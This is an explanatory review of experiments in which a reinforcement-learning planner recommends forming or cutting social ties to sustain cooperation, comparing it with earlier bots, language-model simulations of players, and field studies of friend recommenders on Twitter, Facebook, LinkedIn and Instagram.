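Suppose the critic predicts 10 before a round. The round brings a reward of 1, and the critic then predicts 9.5 for the remaining rounds. These add up to 10.5, so the advantage is 0.5, and training makes the same recommendations slightly more likely in similar situations. A negative advantage would make them less likely. Training also uses the advantage to correct the critic's predictions. The reward combined the players' capital with a measure of the quality of the recommendations.

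Training the planner takes far more games than people could play. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies of the planner from different random starting points, for up to 50 million simulated rounds, or about 3.3 million games of fifteen rounds. Human participants took an average of 26.5 minutes to finish the study, so playing that many games one after another would take nearly 170 years. The 30 copies learned similar policies, and the researchers picked one of the best to test on people.

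### The simulated players

Each simulated player has a fixed disposition to cooperate, θ, drawn at random from a normal distribution. In the first round, the player's chance of cooperating depends only on θ. After that, it also depends on the player's neighbours:

chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where *z* = β₀ + β₁*k* + β₂*n* + β₃*q* + θ.

As before, *k* is the number of neighbours, *n* is how many of them cooperate, and *q* is the share who cooperate. The β values are the same for all simulated players and set how strongly each quantity affects the probability. The formula turns *z* into a probability, which is 50% when *z* is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2.

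Simulated players accept recommendations with one of four fixed probabilities, depending on whether the advice is to make or break a tie and whether the other person just cooperated or defected. McKee and colleagues chose all these values, twelve in total, to match how people behaved in the groups without the learned planner.

These equations leave out how earnings, grudges and the fear of losing ties affect a player's choices. The planner therefore could not learn to deter defection by threatening ostracism. It could influence a simulated player only by changing how many neighbours they had and how many of those cooperated.

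Shirado and Christakis analysed their data with the same three quantities. If the fitted β values follow the pattern they found, a simulated defector is most likely to start cooperating in a small neighbourhood of cooperators. The planner created such neighbourhoods for defectors, so its policy may partly reflect the simulation's equations. Only a test on people could show whether the policy worked outside the simulation.

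### The test with people

McKee and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. About 74% of applicants answered all three questions about the rules correctly and went on to play. The main experiment had 768 people in 48 groups of 16. The software removed people who stopped responding, and across the whole study, groups ended with an average of 14.6 members.

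The experiment compared the learned planner with three other conditions. In the first, the network was static, so nobody could change ties. In the second, a random planner picked 30% of pairs (36) each round and recommended changing each one. In the third, a clustering planner first separated defectors from cooperators, then linked cooperators to each other, and also recommended changes to a random 5% of pairs. Across all four conditions, groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%.

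| Condition | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 | Change in the odds of cooperating, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 11 | 42.8% | −21% |
| Random planner | 13 | 57.0% | −12% |
| Clustering planner | 11 | 61.2% | −7% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% | +4% |

The learned planner did significantly better than each of the others. Cooperation increased only slightly over time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 7% per round, so the planner's main effect was to prevent the usual decline. Groups with the learned planner also accumulated a lot of capital and shared it fairly equally.

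The simulated players were based on data from the other three conditions, so at least some of those groups must have played before the learned planner existed. Participants therefore can't have been randomly assigned to all four conditions at once, and some of the difference in results might come from who signed up later. This is unlikely to explain all of the learned planner's 16-point lead over the clustering planner, especially since later groups with a similar planner did about as well.

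### What the planner learned to do

The planner treats pairs very differently depending on how the two people have just behaved.

| Latest choices of the pair | If they have no tie, it recommends one | If they have a tie, it recommends cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% of the time | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

Early in the game, the planner recommends many ties between cooperators and defectors (the middle row). Later it recommends fewer and suggests cutting more of the existing ones. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with cooperators in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four.

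McKee and colleagues also report how many pairs of each kind the planner faced, covering all 120 pairs in every round. From these counts, we estimate that 77% of possible ties existed on average, or about 11.6 neighbours per person.

| Average over the whole game | Neighbours | Neighbours who cooperated | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 12.4 | 10.2 | 0.40 |
| Defectors | 9.0 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

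The counts also imply that the learned planner made about 35 recommendations a round, almost the same as the random planner's 36, so it did better because of which ties it picked rather than because it gave people more chances to change them.

By the last round, cooperators had about six more neighbours than defectors. McKee and colleagues describe the result as a core-periphery network, with a densely connected centre and a sparser edge whose members connect mainly to the centre. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core, and defectors 61.2% of the periphery. Around the middle of the game, a typical defector had few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators. The averages in the table are less extreme, probably because they include early rounds and people who had only just defected and still had most of their ties.

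The learned planner's network had almost no assortment. At the end of the game, its cooperators were no more likely than its defectors to have cooperating neighbours, whereas the clustering planner separated the two groups slightly but significantly. Many theories of cooperation rely on assortment to make cooperation profitable, but in this experiment defectors earned at least as much as cooperators, on average, in every round.

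That comparison covers only one round at a time. Someone who defects might lose ties or lead others to defect, and so earn less over the whole game than by cooperating. But the planner clearly did not work by making defectors visibly poorer than everyone else.

### What the follow-up experiments rule out

A neural network's success might depend on a pattern that people can't detect. To check this, McKee and colleagues wrote a much simpler program, the encouragement planner. It uses only a pair's latest choices, whether they have a tie, and the round number. For example, it recommends cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last.

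In 14 new groups, the encouragement planner raised cooperation about as much as the learned planner and produced the same core-periphery shape. Once the rule was known, a planner therefore didn't need to read the whole map of ties. Reinforcement learning helped discover the rule, but an organisation could apply the rule with a short table of probabilities that anyone could inspect.

Two more experiments tested whether the dense networks alone explained the result. A choice-blind planner was designed to produce as many ties as the learned planner while ignoring how people behaved. In 12 groups, the odds of cooperating fell by about 16% a round. A maximum-density planner tried to create every possible tie. In 13 groups, the odds fell by about 40% a round, much faster than on static networks. Having many neighbours helped people only when the planner took behaviour into account in choosing those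 neighbours.

McKee and colleagues conclude that an encouraging approach to defectors is valuable and sufficient, but the experiments do not show that it is necessary. The encouragement planner also copies the rest of the learned policy, linking cooperators to each other and separating defectors from each other, and these two practices might produce most of the benefit. None of the planners tested kept both practices while cutting every tie between cooperators and defectors from the start. Testing one that did would help settle whether encouragement is necessary.

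### Why the results differ from those of the 2020 bots

Separating people from defectors raised cooperation to 79.4% in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, but cooperation fell to 61.2% under the clustering planner. McKee and colleagues present this planner as following the earlier work, though it differs from the break rule in ways that could have affected the result.

| | Break rule, 2020 | Clustering planner, 2023 | Learned planner, 2023 |
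|---|---|---|---|
| Ties between a cooperator and a defector | Cuts them | Cuts them | Adds many early, cuts more later |
| Ties between two defectors | Cuts them | Mostly leaves them | Cuts them |
| Missing ties between two cooperators | Makes no extra offers | Adds them | Adds them |
| Bot neighbour that always cooperates | One per person | None | None |
| Rounds | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Groups | 8 | 11 | 13 |
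| Cooperation in the last round | 79.4% | 61.2% | 77.7% |

The second row may explain much of the difference. The 2020 bots offered everyone, including defectors, a chance to cut ties with defectors. Both successful systems therefore broke up groups of defectors, while the clustering planner left defectors tied to each other. A defector whose remaining neighbours all defect has little reason to change. According to the 2020 estimates, separating two defectors makes both more likely to cooperate.

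The bots may also have helped. Under the break rule, a defector who lost most of their human neighbours still had a neighbour who always cooperated. This is a little like the small, cooperative neighbourhoods that the learned planner creates. Always-cooperating bots had almost no effect on their own, but they might have worked better combined with chances to leave defectors. The random conditions fit this idea. With bots, random offers for up to about 22 pairs a round kept cooperation steady, whereas in 2023 random recommendations for 36 pairs a round did not.

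Other differences could also explain the result. The 2020 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the later ones from Prolific. The groups with the break rule happened to start with less cooperation, which left more room for improvement, and they played for twice as long. Only an experiment that ran both rules on the same platform, with and without bots, could separate these causes.

The second conflict concerns introductions. Cooperation fell to 31.7% when the 2020 bots introduced people to cooperators, although the learned planner also introduces many defectors to cooperators. The main difference is that the 2020 bots in that condition only added ties. A cooperator who gained a defecting neighbour could leave only if the computer picked that pair, which had a 5% chance, and then picked the cooperator to decide, which halved the chance to 2.5% a round. The learned planner recommended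 cutting half of all ties between cooperators and defectors in an average round, so a bad introduction could end quickly.

The learned planner also gave cooperators more protection from the influence of defectors. When someone with three cooperators among five neighbours gains a defecting neighbour, the share of cooperators falls from 60% to 50%, but for someone with ten neighbours who all cooperate, it falls only from 100% to 91%. According to the 2020 estimates, gaining a cooperating neighbour hardly changes a person's own behaviour, so the learned planner could increase cooperators' earnings by adding ties between them almost without limit.

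The single bot with a mixed strategy removed defectors first and made introductions later, whereas the learned planner first tied defectors to cooperators and became stricter over time. Being patient at first may give defectors a chance to respond to cooperative neighbours while most of the group still cooperates. Being strict later may prevent those who don't respond from discouraging the cooperators. No experiment has reversed the order while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is still a guess.

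### Cooperation where the theory rules it out

Several groups with the learned planner became fully connected, and people under this planner had an average of 11.6 ties. In the basic evolutionary model, selection never favours cooperation in a fully connected group, or in any group of sixteen where everyone has the same number of ties, if that number is at least eight.

According to the formula of Allen and colleagues, cooperation can spread in a fully connected group if each person has one especially close partner. With sixteen people and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, that tie would have to be about 41 times as strong as each of the others. In the laboratory game, all ties are equally strong.

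The temptation to defect was also highest in these groups. In a fully connected group of sixteen cooperators, each person earns 0.75 a round. Anyone who defected would earn 1.50 in that round, and the others would together earn 1.50 less.

Full connection was probably a result of cooperation and not its cause. The planner links almost every pair of cooperators, so if everybody cooperates, it recommends a complete network. When the maximum-density planner pushed people towards full connection regardless of their behaviour, cooperation collapsed, as the theory predicts. But the theory does not describe what people do in a dense network that they reached by cooperating.

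The models' main error is assuming that people copy whoever earns more. Under the learned planner, cooperation rose even though defectors earned nearly twice as much as cooperators. This is also a problem for the models in which people change their ties, because in those models cooperation spreads once cooperators start to earn more. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform might explain why people cooperated. Both would make people respond to what their neighbours do, regardless of what those neighbours earn.

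The results do not refute the mathematics, because the exact formulas assume that payoffs influence behaviour only slightly, and such an influence would hardly show up within fifteen rounds. It might still reduce cooperation over hundreds of rounds, as people noticed that defectors did better. But for a planner working with a group over a few dozen rounds, the cooperation threshold is a poor guide to which ties to recommend.

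### How far simulated players can stand in for people

The learned planner worked on people even though it had trained only on equations with twelve fitted parameters. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) suggests this was not just luck. It describes a planner trained to divide a shared pool of money among four players, who decide how much to return. The simulated players used in training were neural networks that imitated people who had played under a range of hand-written rules. The learned planner used a different rule, but the simulated players still closely predicted its effects on new human groups, including total earnings, inequality and how long the pool lasted. As with the encouragement planner, a simple rule based on the learned policy did about as well, and players liked it better.

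Both studies fitted their simulated players to people playing the same game and tested the planner over a similar number of rounds. Predictions for longer games are less certain. Koster and colleagues' simulated players would have kept games going for an average of 271 rounds under the learned planner, but the human games in that comparison stopped at 40.

A planner trained on theoretical players could learn a quite different policy. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a planner that divides resources among players on a network. Its simulated players follow the Fermi rule, under which a player is more likely to copy a neighbour the more that neighbour out-earns them. Letting defectors earn more than cooperators would tend to spread defection under this rule, so a rewiring planner trained on these players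 would probably never have found the policy that worked on people.

Attempts to replace human data with games played by language models have so far had discouraging results. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 cooperated less with fixed neighbours than when the computer reshuffled everyone each round, the opposite of what people had done. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the number of neighbours or the benefit-to-cost ratio. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), when partners were reshuffled, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several openly available models more than 80%.

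A model that reproduces the average level of human cooperation may still misrepresent how individuals behave. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine models with a large human experiment on fixed networks. The best model, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the level period that followed. But on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, individual cooperation rates varied far less among the simulated players than among people, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.17. After defecting, the simulated players on the grid also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with players who chose at random improved the match in some respects but did not correct this reversed response.

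This kind of error would be serious for a rewiring planner, whose main decision is what kind of neighbours to give a defector. If the simulation gets the direction of defectors' response to cooperators wrong, the planner will learn to treat real defectors in the wrong way, even if the simulated group's average cooperation looks realistic.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the rewiring game. Eight language-model agents played 16 rounds with the usual costs and benefits, and could make or break ties after each round. When all eight used the same model, cooperation ranged from 19% to 100% depending on the model and the starting network. Cooperation was 65% with neutral instructions, 93% when the agents were told to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when they were told to maximise their own. The study had no human players for comparison,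 but results that vary this much can't all resemble human behaviour.

Language models reproduce some familiar human patterns. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents that could track each other's reputations isolated defectors and formed clusters of cooperators. But unlike people, they mostly spread positive gossip.

Simulated players might not need to be realistic if they could still show which of two planners would work better. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) offers some support for this from auctions. It reports that language models ranked auction designs in the same order as people did, at a cost of under $400 compared with about $15,000 for a similar human study. It also warns that researchers must check separately whether an effect carries over to people. In cooperation games on networks, even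 the ranking can be wrong, since GPT-4 reversed the human order of fixed and reshuffled groups.

Many of these models are small or out of date by late 2026, and newer ones may imitate people better. But more capable models will not necessarily do so, because developers mostly train language models to be helpful assistants, not to reproduce the variety of human behaviour, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues point out. Language models could still help researchers find flaws in a planner cheaply before recruiting participants. For training a planner, the better-supported method is still to record how people respond to changes in their ties and fit the simulated players to those records.

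## Evidence from friend recommenders on real platforms

Link recommenders such as Facebook's and LinkedIn's "People You May Know" and Twitter's "Who to Follow" have changed the ties of many millions of people. The field evidence therefore covers far more people than the laboratory experiments, over months or years instead of half an hour. But the platforms built these features to get people to connect, and the studies measure effects on the network, site activity and people's jobs rather than on cooperation. The studies still show how strongly suggestions can reshape a real network, which matters for any planner, whatever its purpose.

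### How a link recommender works

A typical link recommender first collects candidates, mostly friends of friends, because two people who share a contact are much more likely to know each other than two random users. It then scores each candidate, usually based on the estimated chance that a tie will form, and shows the user the candidates with the highest scores.

Recommending ties across a whole platform requires a complete record of who is connected to whom. *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013) describes how Twitter's engineers kept the entire network in the memory of a single server when they built "Who to Follow". The service soon created millions of ties a day.

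Platforms score potential connections according to their own goals. For people who joined in 2016, Twitter drew candidates from their imported phone and email contacts and from accounts close to those contacts. It then ranked the candidates by how likely they and the new user were to follow each other. LinkedIn's recommender combined three estimates: how likely the user was to send an invitation, how likely the other person was to accept it, and how much the two would interact once connected. The company chose the weight of each estimate.

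In a simplified example of such a score, Ana has a 30% chance of inviting Ben, who has a 50% chance of accepting if invited. She has a 10% chance of inviting Cy, who has a 90% chance of accepting. The chance of a tie is 15% with Ben and 9% with Cy, so Ben ranks first. Ben's willingness to help Ana affects the score only to the extent that it affects whether they connect and interact.

Meta, X (formerly Twitter) and LinkedIn still publicly name shared connections and common interests as key factors in their friend recommendations, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026).

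| | Typical link recommender | Learned planner in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs it considers | Mostly friends of friends | Every pair in the group |
| What it knows about people | Their ties, contacts and activity | Whether each person just cooperated |
| What it suggests | New ties | New ties and cuts |
| What it is built to increase | Ties and interaction | The players' capital and the quality of its recommendations |

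In the laboratory game, a system that maximised the number of new ties would probably learn to suggest cooperators to everyone, since almost anybody gains from a tie with a cooperator. This strategy is close to Shirado and Christakis's introduction rule, which did not raise cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because players in that experiment, unlike people on Facebook and LinkedIn, could not refuse a new tie. Still, the result shows that a system can be good at creating ties people want without making the group more cooperative.

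### Twitter's new feature and who gained followers

Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010 and rolled it out to all users within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the weeks before and after. Twitter ties run one way, so a person can gain a follower without following back.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New ties per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
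| New ties to people with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% |
| New ties that the other person eventually returned | 38% | 36% |
| New ties that completed at least one triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Median number of triangles per new tie | 5 | 7 |

A triangle is three people who all have ties with each other. A tie between two people who share seven contacts completes seven triangles, so the last row means that new ties increasingly joined people with more contacts in common.

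The feature helped accounts of all sizes gain followers, but it helped popular accounts most. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers gained new ones about 15% faster than before, while those with more than 100,000 gained them about 50% faster.

The obvious explanation is that the recommender favoured popular people, but Su and colleagues show that this is mostly wrong. They model a friend-of-friend suggestion as two random steps: pick someone the user follows, then pick someone that person follows. If ties are otherwise random, the chance that the suggestion is a particular person is approximately

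that person's followers / all ties in the network.

Someone with 10,000 followers therefore appears 100 times as often as someone with 100, which would give both the same percentage growth. Data from 2015 roughly fit the formula. Suggestions per follower varied by at most a factor of two across the range of popularity, and the most popular accounts received fewer per follower than less popular ones.

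The imbalance arose because the largest accounts were growing more slowly, in percentage terms, before the recommender existed. Accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If suggestions added 0.05 percentage points a day to both, the larger accounts would grow 50% faster than before and the smaller ones about 17% faster, which is close to what happened. Users also clicked "follow" more than three times as often as average when the suggestion was a very popular account.

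A recommender can apply the same rule to everyone and still shift a network's connections towards people who are already popular. The largest accounts continued to grow more slowly than the others in percentage terms, though.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change in the same week could have caused the increase. But the increase was sudden, and Twitter released no other major product at the time. A harder problem is that some of the extra ties may have formed later anyway, without the feature. The data also leave out ties that people dropped within the first year.

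An earlier experiment at IBM supports the main finding. According to Su and colleagues, Daly and colleagues divided users of the company's internal social network into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from one of four algorithms. The friend-of-friend algorithm again gave the greatest advantage to people who were already popular.

### Facebook's jump in friendships

Facebook friendships need both people's consent, which makes them more like the ties in the laboratory studies that required mutual agreement. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, examined what happened in Facebook's New Orleans network when "People You May Know" appeared on 26 March 2008. Without access to Facebook's internal tests, they used data that other researchers had collected from visible profiles.

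The method fits one curve to the days before the launch and another to the days after, then measures the gap between them on the launch date. If nothing else changed that day, the gap is the effect of the feature. Before the launch, people added an average of 314 ties a day. The estimated jump was 319 ties a day when the curves followed the days closest to the launch, and fell to 201 as the method gave more weight to days further away. The feature therefore increased new ties by between 64% and 102%.

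The launch also changed the kind of tie people formed. Before it, each new tie completed about six triangles on average, meaning that the two new friends had about six visible friends in common. The launch raised this by 3.85, or 63.8%, to almost ten. Malik and Pfeffer cite an earlier analysis by Zignani and colleagues, which found that about 60% of the increase consisted of ties that could have formed more than six months earlier.

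The data cover only about half of the users in the network, and about 41% of the ties have no date. These gaps make the exact numbers uncertain, but they are very unlikely to have caused a sudden jump on launch day.

The extra triangles may or may not help cooperation. In the experiment with 2,675 participants, clustering was linked to cooperation only in fixed networks. In Fotouhi and colleagues' model, a few ties between separate groups promote cooperation, but a system that looks for people with many mutual friends will rarely suggest those ties. The model assumes that people copy successful neighbours, so it can't show whether Facebook's feature helped or harmed cooperation in New Orleans.

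### LinkedIn's experiments on weak ties and jobs

The strongest field evidence comes from LinkedIn because the company randomly assigned people to different versions of its recommender. These experiments ran between 2015 and 2019 on more than 20 million people and later led to a dispute over consent. Some versions created more ties between people with many mutual contacts, while others created more ties between people with few. Researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford used the results to test the famous sociological idea that weak ties, such as those with distant acquaintances, are especially useful for finding work because they bring news from outside a person's usual circle.

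The 2015 experiment covered more than four million people, nearly all in the United States, who formed over 19 million ties. The 2019 experiment covered more than 16 million people worldwide. They formed about two billion ties, sent more than 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs.

The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how often the two people sent each other messages. The other was the share of their contacts that they had in common:

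strength = mutual contacts / (contacts of the first + contacts of the second − mutual contacts − 2).

Subtracting 2 removes the two people from each other's contact lists. If each has 100 contacts and they share ten, they know 188 other people between them, and the strength is 10/188, or about 5%.

A tie counted as having led to a job if one person joined the other's employer at least a year after the two had connected and at least a year after the other person reported working there.

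The researchers used only the differences in weak ties that came from the random assignment. Simply comparing people with many and few weak ties would be misleading, because looking for work can itself lead people to add distant acquaintances. Suppose one version of the recommender leads to 500 extra weak ties and one extra job move per 1,000 people. Each extra tie then accounts for 1/500 of a job move, as long as the version affects people's jobs only through the ties they form.

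Measured by mutual contacts, moderately weak ties were the most useful. The chance that a new tie would lead to a job rose with each additional mutual contact up to about ten, then fell. Measured by messages, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest helped least. In simple correlations, however, stronger ties appeared better for finding jobs, the same pattern earlier studies had reported.

The results also varied by industry. The researchers measured job applications because too little time had passed since the 2019 experiment to observe job moves. Weak ties led to more applications in industries that rely heavily on software or suit remote work, while strong ties led to more in industries with less software and fewer robots.

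A fairly small adjustment to a recommender's scoring can therefore change where people work. The kind of tie the recommender suggests matters as well as the number. If the same curve held on Facebook, a feature that raised the average number of mutual friends from six to ten would have moved new ties towards the most useful range, and one that raised it much further would have overshot that range. But the value of a tie depends on the platform. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), which used choice experiments with 19,923 users in the United States, found that people valued stronger ties more on Facebook and Instagram, and weaker ties more on LinkedIn and X.

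Passing on a job lead is arguably cooperation, since it takes some effort and benefits someone else. This is the closest the field evidence comes to the laboratory game, but the resemblance is limited. The data show that one person joined another's employer, but not whether the other person helped. They also can't show that LinkedIn's members gained as a group, because someone who gets a job through a contact may take it from another applicant. In the laboratory game, by contrast, every act of cooperation gives others more than the cooperator gives up.

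### When a correlation misleads

Randomised experiments on LinkedIn and Twitter both contradicted what correlations between people's networks and their behaviour had suggested. On Twitter, people whose contacts belong to several separate circles tend to stay on the platform longer. A platform might conclude from that correlation alone that it should suggest more varied contacts.

Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, tested this on people who joined Twitter in 2016. Of 4.2 million new users, they selected the roughly 500,000 for whom Twitter had enough candidates from at least three circles, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. One group saw the usual suggestions. For the other three, the top 20 suggestions came from one, two and three circles respectively.

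Most people followed some suggestions and ignored others, which blurred the differences between the groups. The analysis therefore focused on the 2% or so who followed all 20, many of them probably by pressing a "follow all" button. Among these people, the accounts in the least varied group were 64% more similar to each other than those in the most varied group, measured by shared followers.

The variety made no detectable difference to whether people were still using Twitter three months later, or to how much they posted and liked. The correlation was already much weaker among the 500,000 eligible people than among all new users, which suggests that it mostly reflected differences between the people themselves. But people willing to follow 20 suggested accounts at once are unusual, so variety might still benefit everyone else.

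A designer of a cooperation planner could make the same mistake. Cooperative groups may have a recognisable shape, such as the dense core that formed under the learned planner. But the failure of McKee and colleagues' choice-blind planner suggests that building this shape doesn't necessarily make people cooperate.

### Who becomes less visible

People whom the recommender rarely suggests miss ties they never learn about. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, describes a study of this on Instagram by Stoica, Chaintreau and colleagues at Columbia University. They used data on 550,000 users from 2014, before the site automatically prompted users to connect with friends of friends, and calculated whom two standard algorithms would suggest.

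Women made up 54% of the sample, but their photos were slightly less likely to get likes and comments. Part of the reason was homophily, people's tendency to interact with others like themselves. Men were 1.2 times as likely to respond to other men's photos as to women's, while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1.

The algorithms turned this small imbalance into a large one. On a measure of visibility based on reaching at least ten other users, the figure for women fell from 48% in the original data to 36% under an algorithm that scores people by their shared contacts, and to 30% under one that takes random steps through friends of friends. Women outnumbered men among the most popular 0.1% of accounts, yet the algorithms were far more likely to suggest the men.

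The formula for Twitter helps explain why. In a network where ties are random apart from people's popularity, friend-of-friend suggestions are proportional to existing followers, so women would keep roughly the share they had. With homophily, the small preference for one's own gender affects both steps of a friend-of-friend path, so a path that starts from a man is more likely to pass through another man and end at a third.

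The study shows what standard algorithms do with a real network, but nobody observed these suggestions on the live site. It doesn't show whether users would have accepted them or whether Instagram's later recommender behaved the same way.

Women were the majority here, so being outnumbered can't explain their loss of visibility. Simulations of minority groups give mixed results. *Link recommendations* (2022) models networks in which a minority makes up 30% of people, and measures how many of its members rank among the most central 10%. Whether the minority becomes more or less visible depends on which of five algorithms makes the suggestions and how much the members of each group already connect with each other. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021) simulates many rounds of recommendations and finds that a minority whose members mostly connect with each other gains exposure,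 while one that mixes widely loses it.

If that pattern holds on real platforms, friend-of-friend suggestions favour groups that keep to themselves over groups that mix. A cooperation planner that drew its candidates from these suggestions would inherit the bias, even if it chose among those candidates only by their behaviour.

### What models add about the long run

Field studies rarely follow a network for long, and they can't compare a platform with an identical one that lacks the recommender. Simulations can provide that comparison. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions at first make people's numbers of ties more equal, but in the long run they can make them much less equal. In that case, a brief test would lead a platform to the wrong conclusion about the feature's effect.

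The effects in these simulations also outlast the recommender. A suggested tie gives two people new friends of friends, some of whom they go on to meet without any suggestion. A planner who switched off the recommender would not return the group to the network it would otherwise have had, because those ties would remain and continue to influence which new ones form.

Other researchers have modelled whether recommenders drive people's opinions apart. In the model of Dantas Franco and colleagues, each person holds a negative, neutral or positive opinion of any strength on one topic. In every round, each person gains one suggested tie and drops one existing tie at random. Everyone's opinion then moves towards the opinions of the people they are tied to, while fading slightly towards neutral.

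The recommender picks each new contact *j* for person *i* with probability

ρ*H*<sub>ij</sub> + (1 − ρ)*S*<sub>ij</sub>.

*H* is higher when two people have similar opinions, and *S* is higher when they share more contacts. The weight ρ runs from 0, where only shared contacts count, to 1, where only opinions count. Another setting controls how strongly the recommender responds to similarity. When it is 1, someone with ten shared contacts is about ten times as likely to be picked through *S* as someone with one. When it is 3, they are about 1,000 times as likely.

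With random suggestions, everyone in the model ends up agreeing, so any lasting division comes from the recommender. Division appears for every value of ρ once the recommender responds strongly enough to similarity. This includes ρ = 0, which corresponds to an earlier model by Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), so a recommender can divide people by opinion without using any data about their opinions. People with shared contacts influence each other and come to agree, and suggestions based on shared contacts then keep them connected.

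When the recommender relies strongly on similarity of opinion, the network splits into two groups of similar size with opposite views and no ties between them. This happens when the strength of that reliance is only about 1. Relying on shared contacts divides the network only at higher strengths, and tends to produce one large group and many small ones that have broken away.

Opinions were least extreme when the recommender used both people's opinions and their shared contacts. It gave opinions between about half and three quarters of the weight, and responded strongly to opinions but only weakly to shared contacts. With these settings, the network stayed connected and people with different views kept influencing each other. Shared contacts seem to help because they sometimes lead the recommender to suggest connections between people who disagree.

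These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, everyone accepts every suggestion and drops an old tie at random, whereas real users mostly drop ties for a reason. People's opinions also move towards their neighbours' opinions, but very few people changed their opinion in the experiment by Huq and colleagues. The model is more useful for finding possible side effects than for predicting how divided a platform will become.

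One such side effect is relevant to cooperation planners, since a planner that connects people based on similar behavior works like a recommender with a high ρ, but matches them on cooperation instead of opinion. The clustering planner did this, but the learned planner kept most defectors connected to cooperators.

### No field study of cooperation

No field study appears to have tested whether changing a link recommender makes people cooperate more. The Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn studies count ties, followers, visits, posts, job applications and job moves. More ties or activity can accompany arguments or free-riding as well as cooperation. The main studies also describe recommenders that platforms used between 2008 and 2019, and more recent work on how recommenders affect networks is mostly simulations. In 2026, Han and colleagues still listed the effect of algorithmically chosen ties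 on social norms as an open question.

To measure cooperation on a platform, researchers would first need an action that takes one person effort and helps another, such as answering a stranger's technical question. Platforms record many actions of this kind, though without the fixed costs and benefits of the laboratory game. Finding a fair comparison would be harder than finding such an action.

Platforms usually test a feature by giving it to a random sample of users and comparing them with everyone else. This works poorly when the feature creates ties, because a user with the feature may connect to someone in the comparison group. That person's network changes too, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. LinkedIn's researchers addressed this by counting only ties that each member had initiated and by checking that the different versions of the feature did not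 affect how many invitations people received. This approach is suited to measuring what one extra tie does for one person, but it cannot show what would happen if a whole community received a different recommender.

An ordinary test could miss much of a friend recommender's effect. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) simulates platforms on which people post more when their friends do. Launching a recommender for everybody makes the whole network denser, which increases everyone's posting. As the number of new friends rises, the total effect grows rapidly and an ordinary test detects a smaller share of it.

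The laboratory studies avoid this problem because all sixteen people in a group have the same planner and no ties to other groups. A platform can come close to that by dividing its network into clusters of people who mostly have ties with each other, then randomly choosing which clusters get the feature. In the simulations, this method detects most of the effect if the new friends are friends of friends within the same cluster. If the new friends are random users from across the platform, it still detects more than the ordinary test, but the share it detects falls just as fast as the ordinary test's when people add more friends. The ties that look most promising in the theory of cooperation, those between separate groups, would therefore also be the hardest to test in the field.

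## What the planner should maximise

A field test needs a measure of success, and a planner needs one before it can learn anything. "More cooperation" could mean that a larger share of people cooperate, the group earns more, earnings are more equal, people have more ties, or the worst-off person does better. These goals can require opposite changes to the same network.

### When the measures disagree

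Suppose sixteen people have five ties each and 60% of them cooperate. With the laboratory payoffs, the group gains 0.05 for every neighbour of every cooperator, so it earns

16 × 60% × 5 × 0.05 = 2.40 a round.

Now suppose a planner cuts the network to two ties each, and cooperation rises to 90%. The group then earns 16 × 90% × 2 × 0.05 = 1.44. A planner that maximised the cooperation rate would make this change, although it costs the group 40% of its earnings. Even full cooperation would not make up the loss, because sixteen cooperators with two ties each earn only 1.60.

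The next table compares the two networks on other measures, assuming that each person's neighbours are representative of the whole group. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone earns the same to nearly 1 when one person earns everything.

| | Five ties each, 60% cooperate | Two ties each, 90% cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Ties in the group | 40 | 16 |
| Total earnings per round | 2.40 | 1.44 |
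| Earnings of a cooperator | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Earnings of a defector | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Cooperators are the worst off in both networks, but they earn more in the sparse one. Someone who cared most about equality or about the worst-off would therefore cut the ties, though someone who cared about total earnings would not. So cutting them is not simply a mistake caused by a crude measure.

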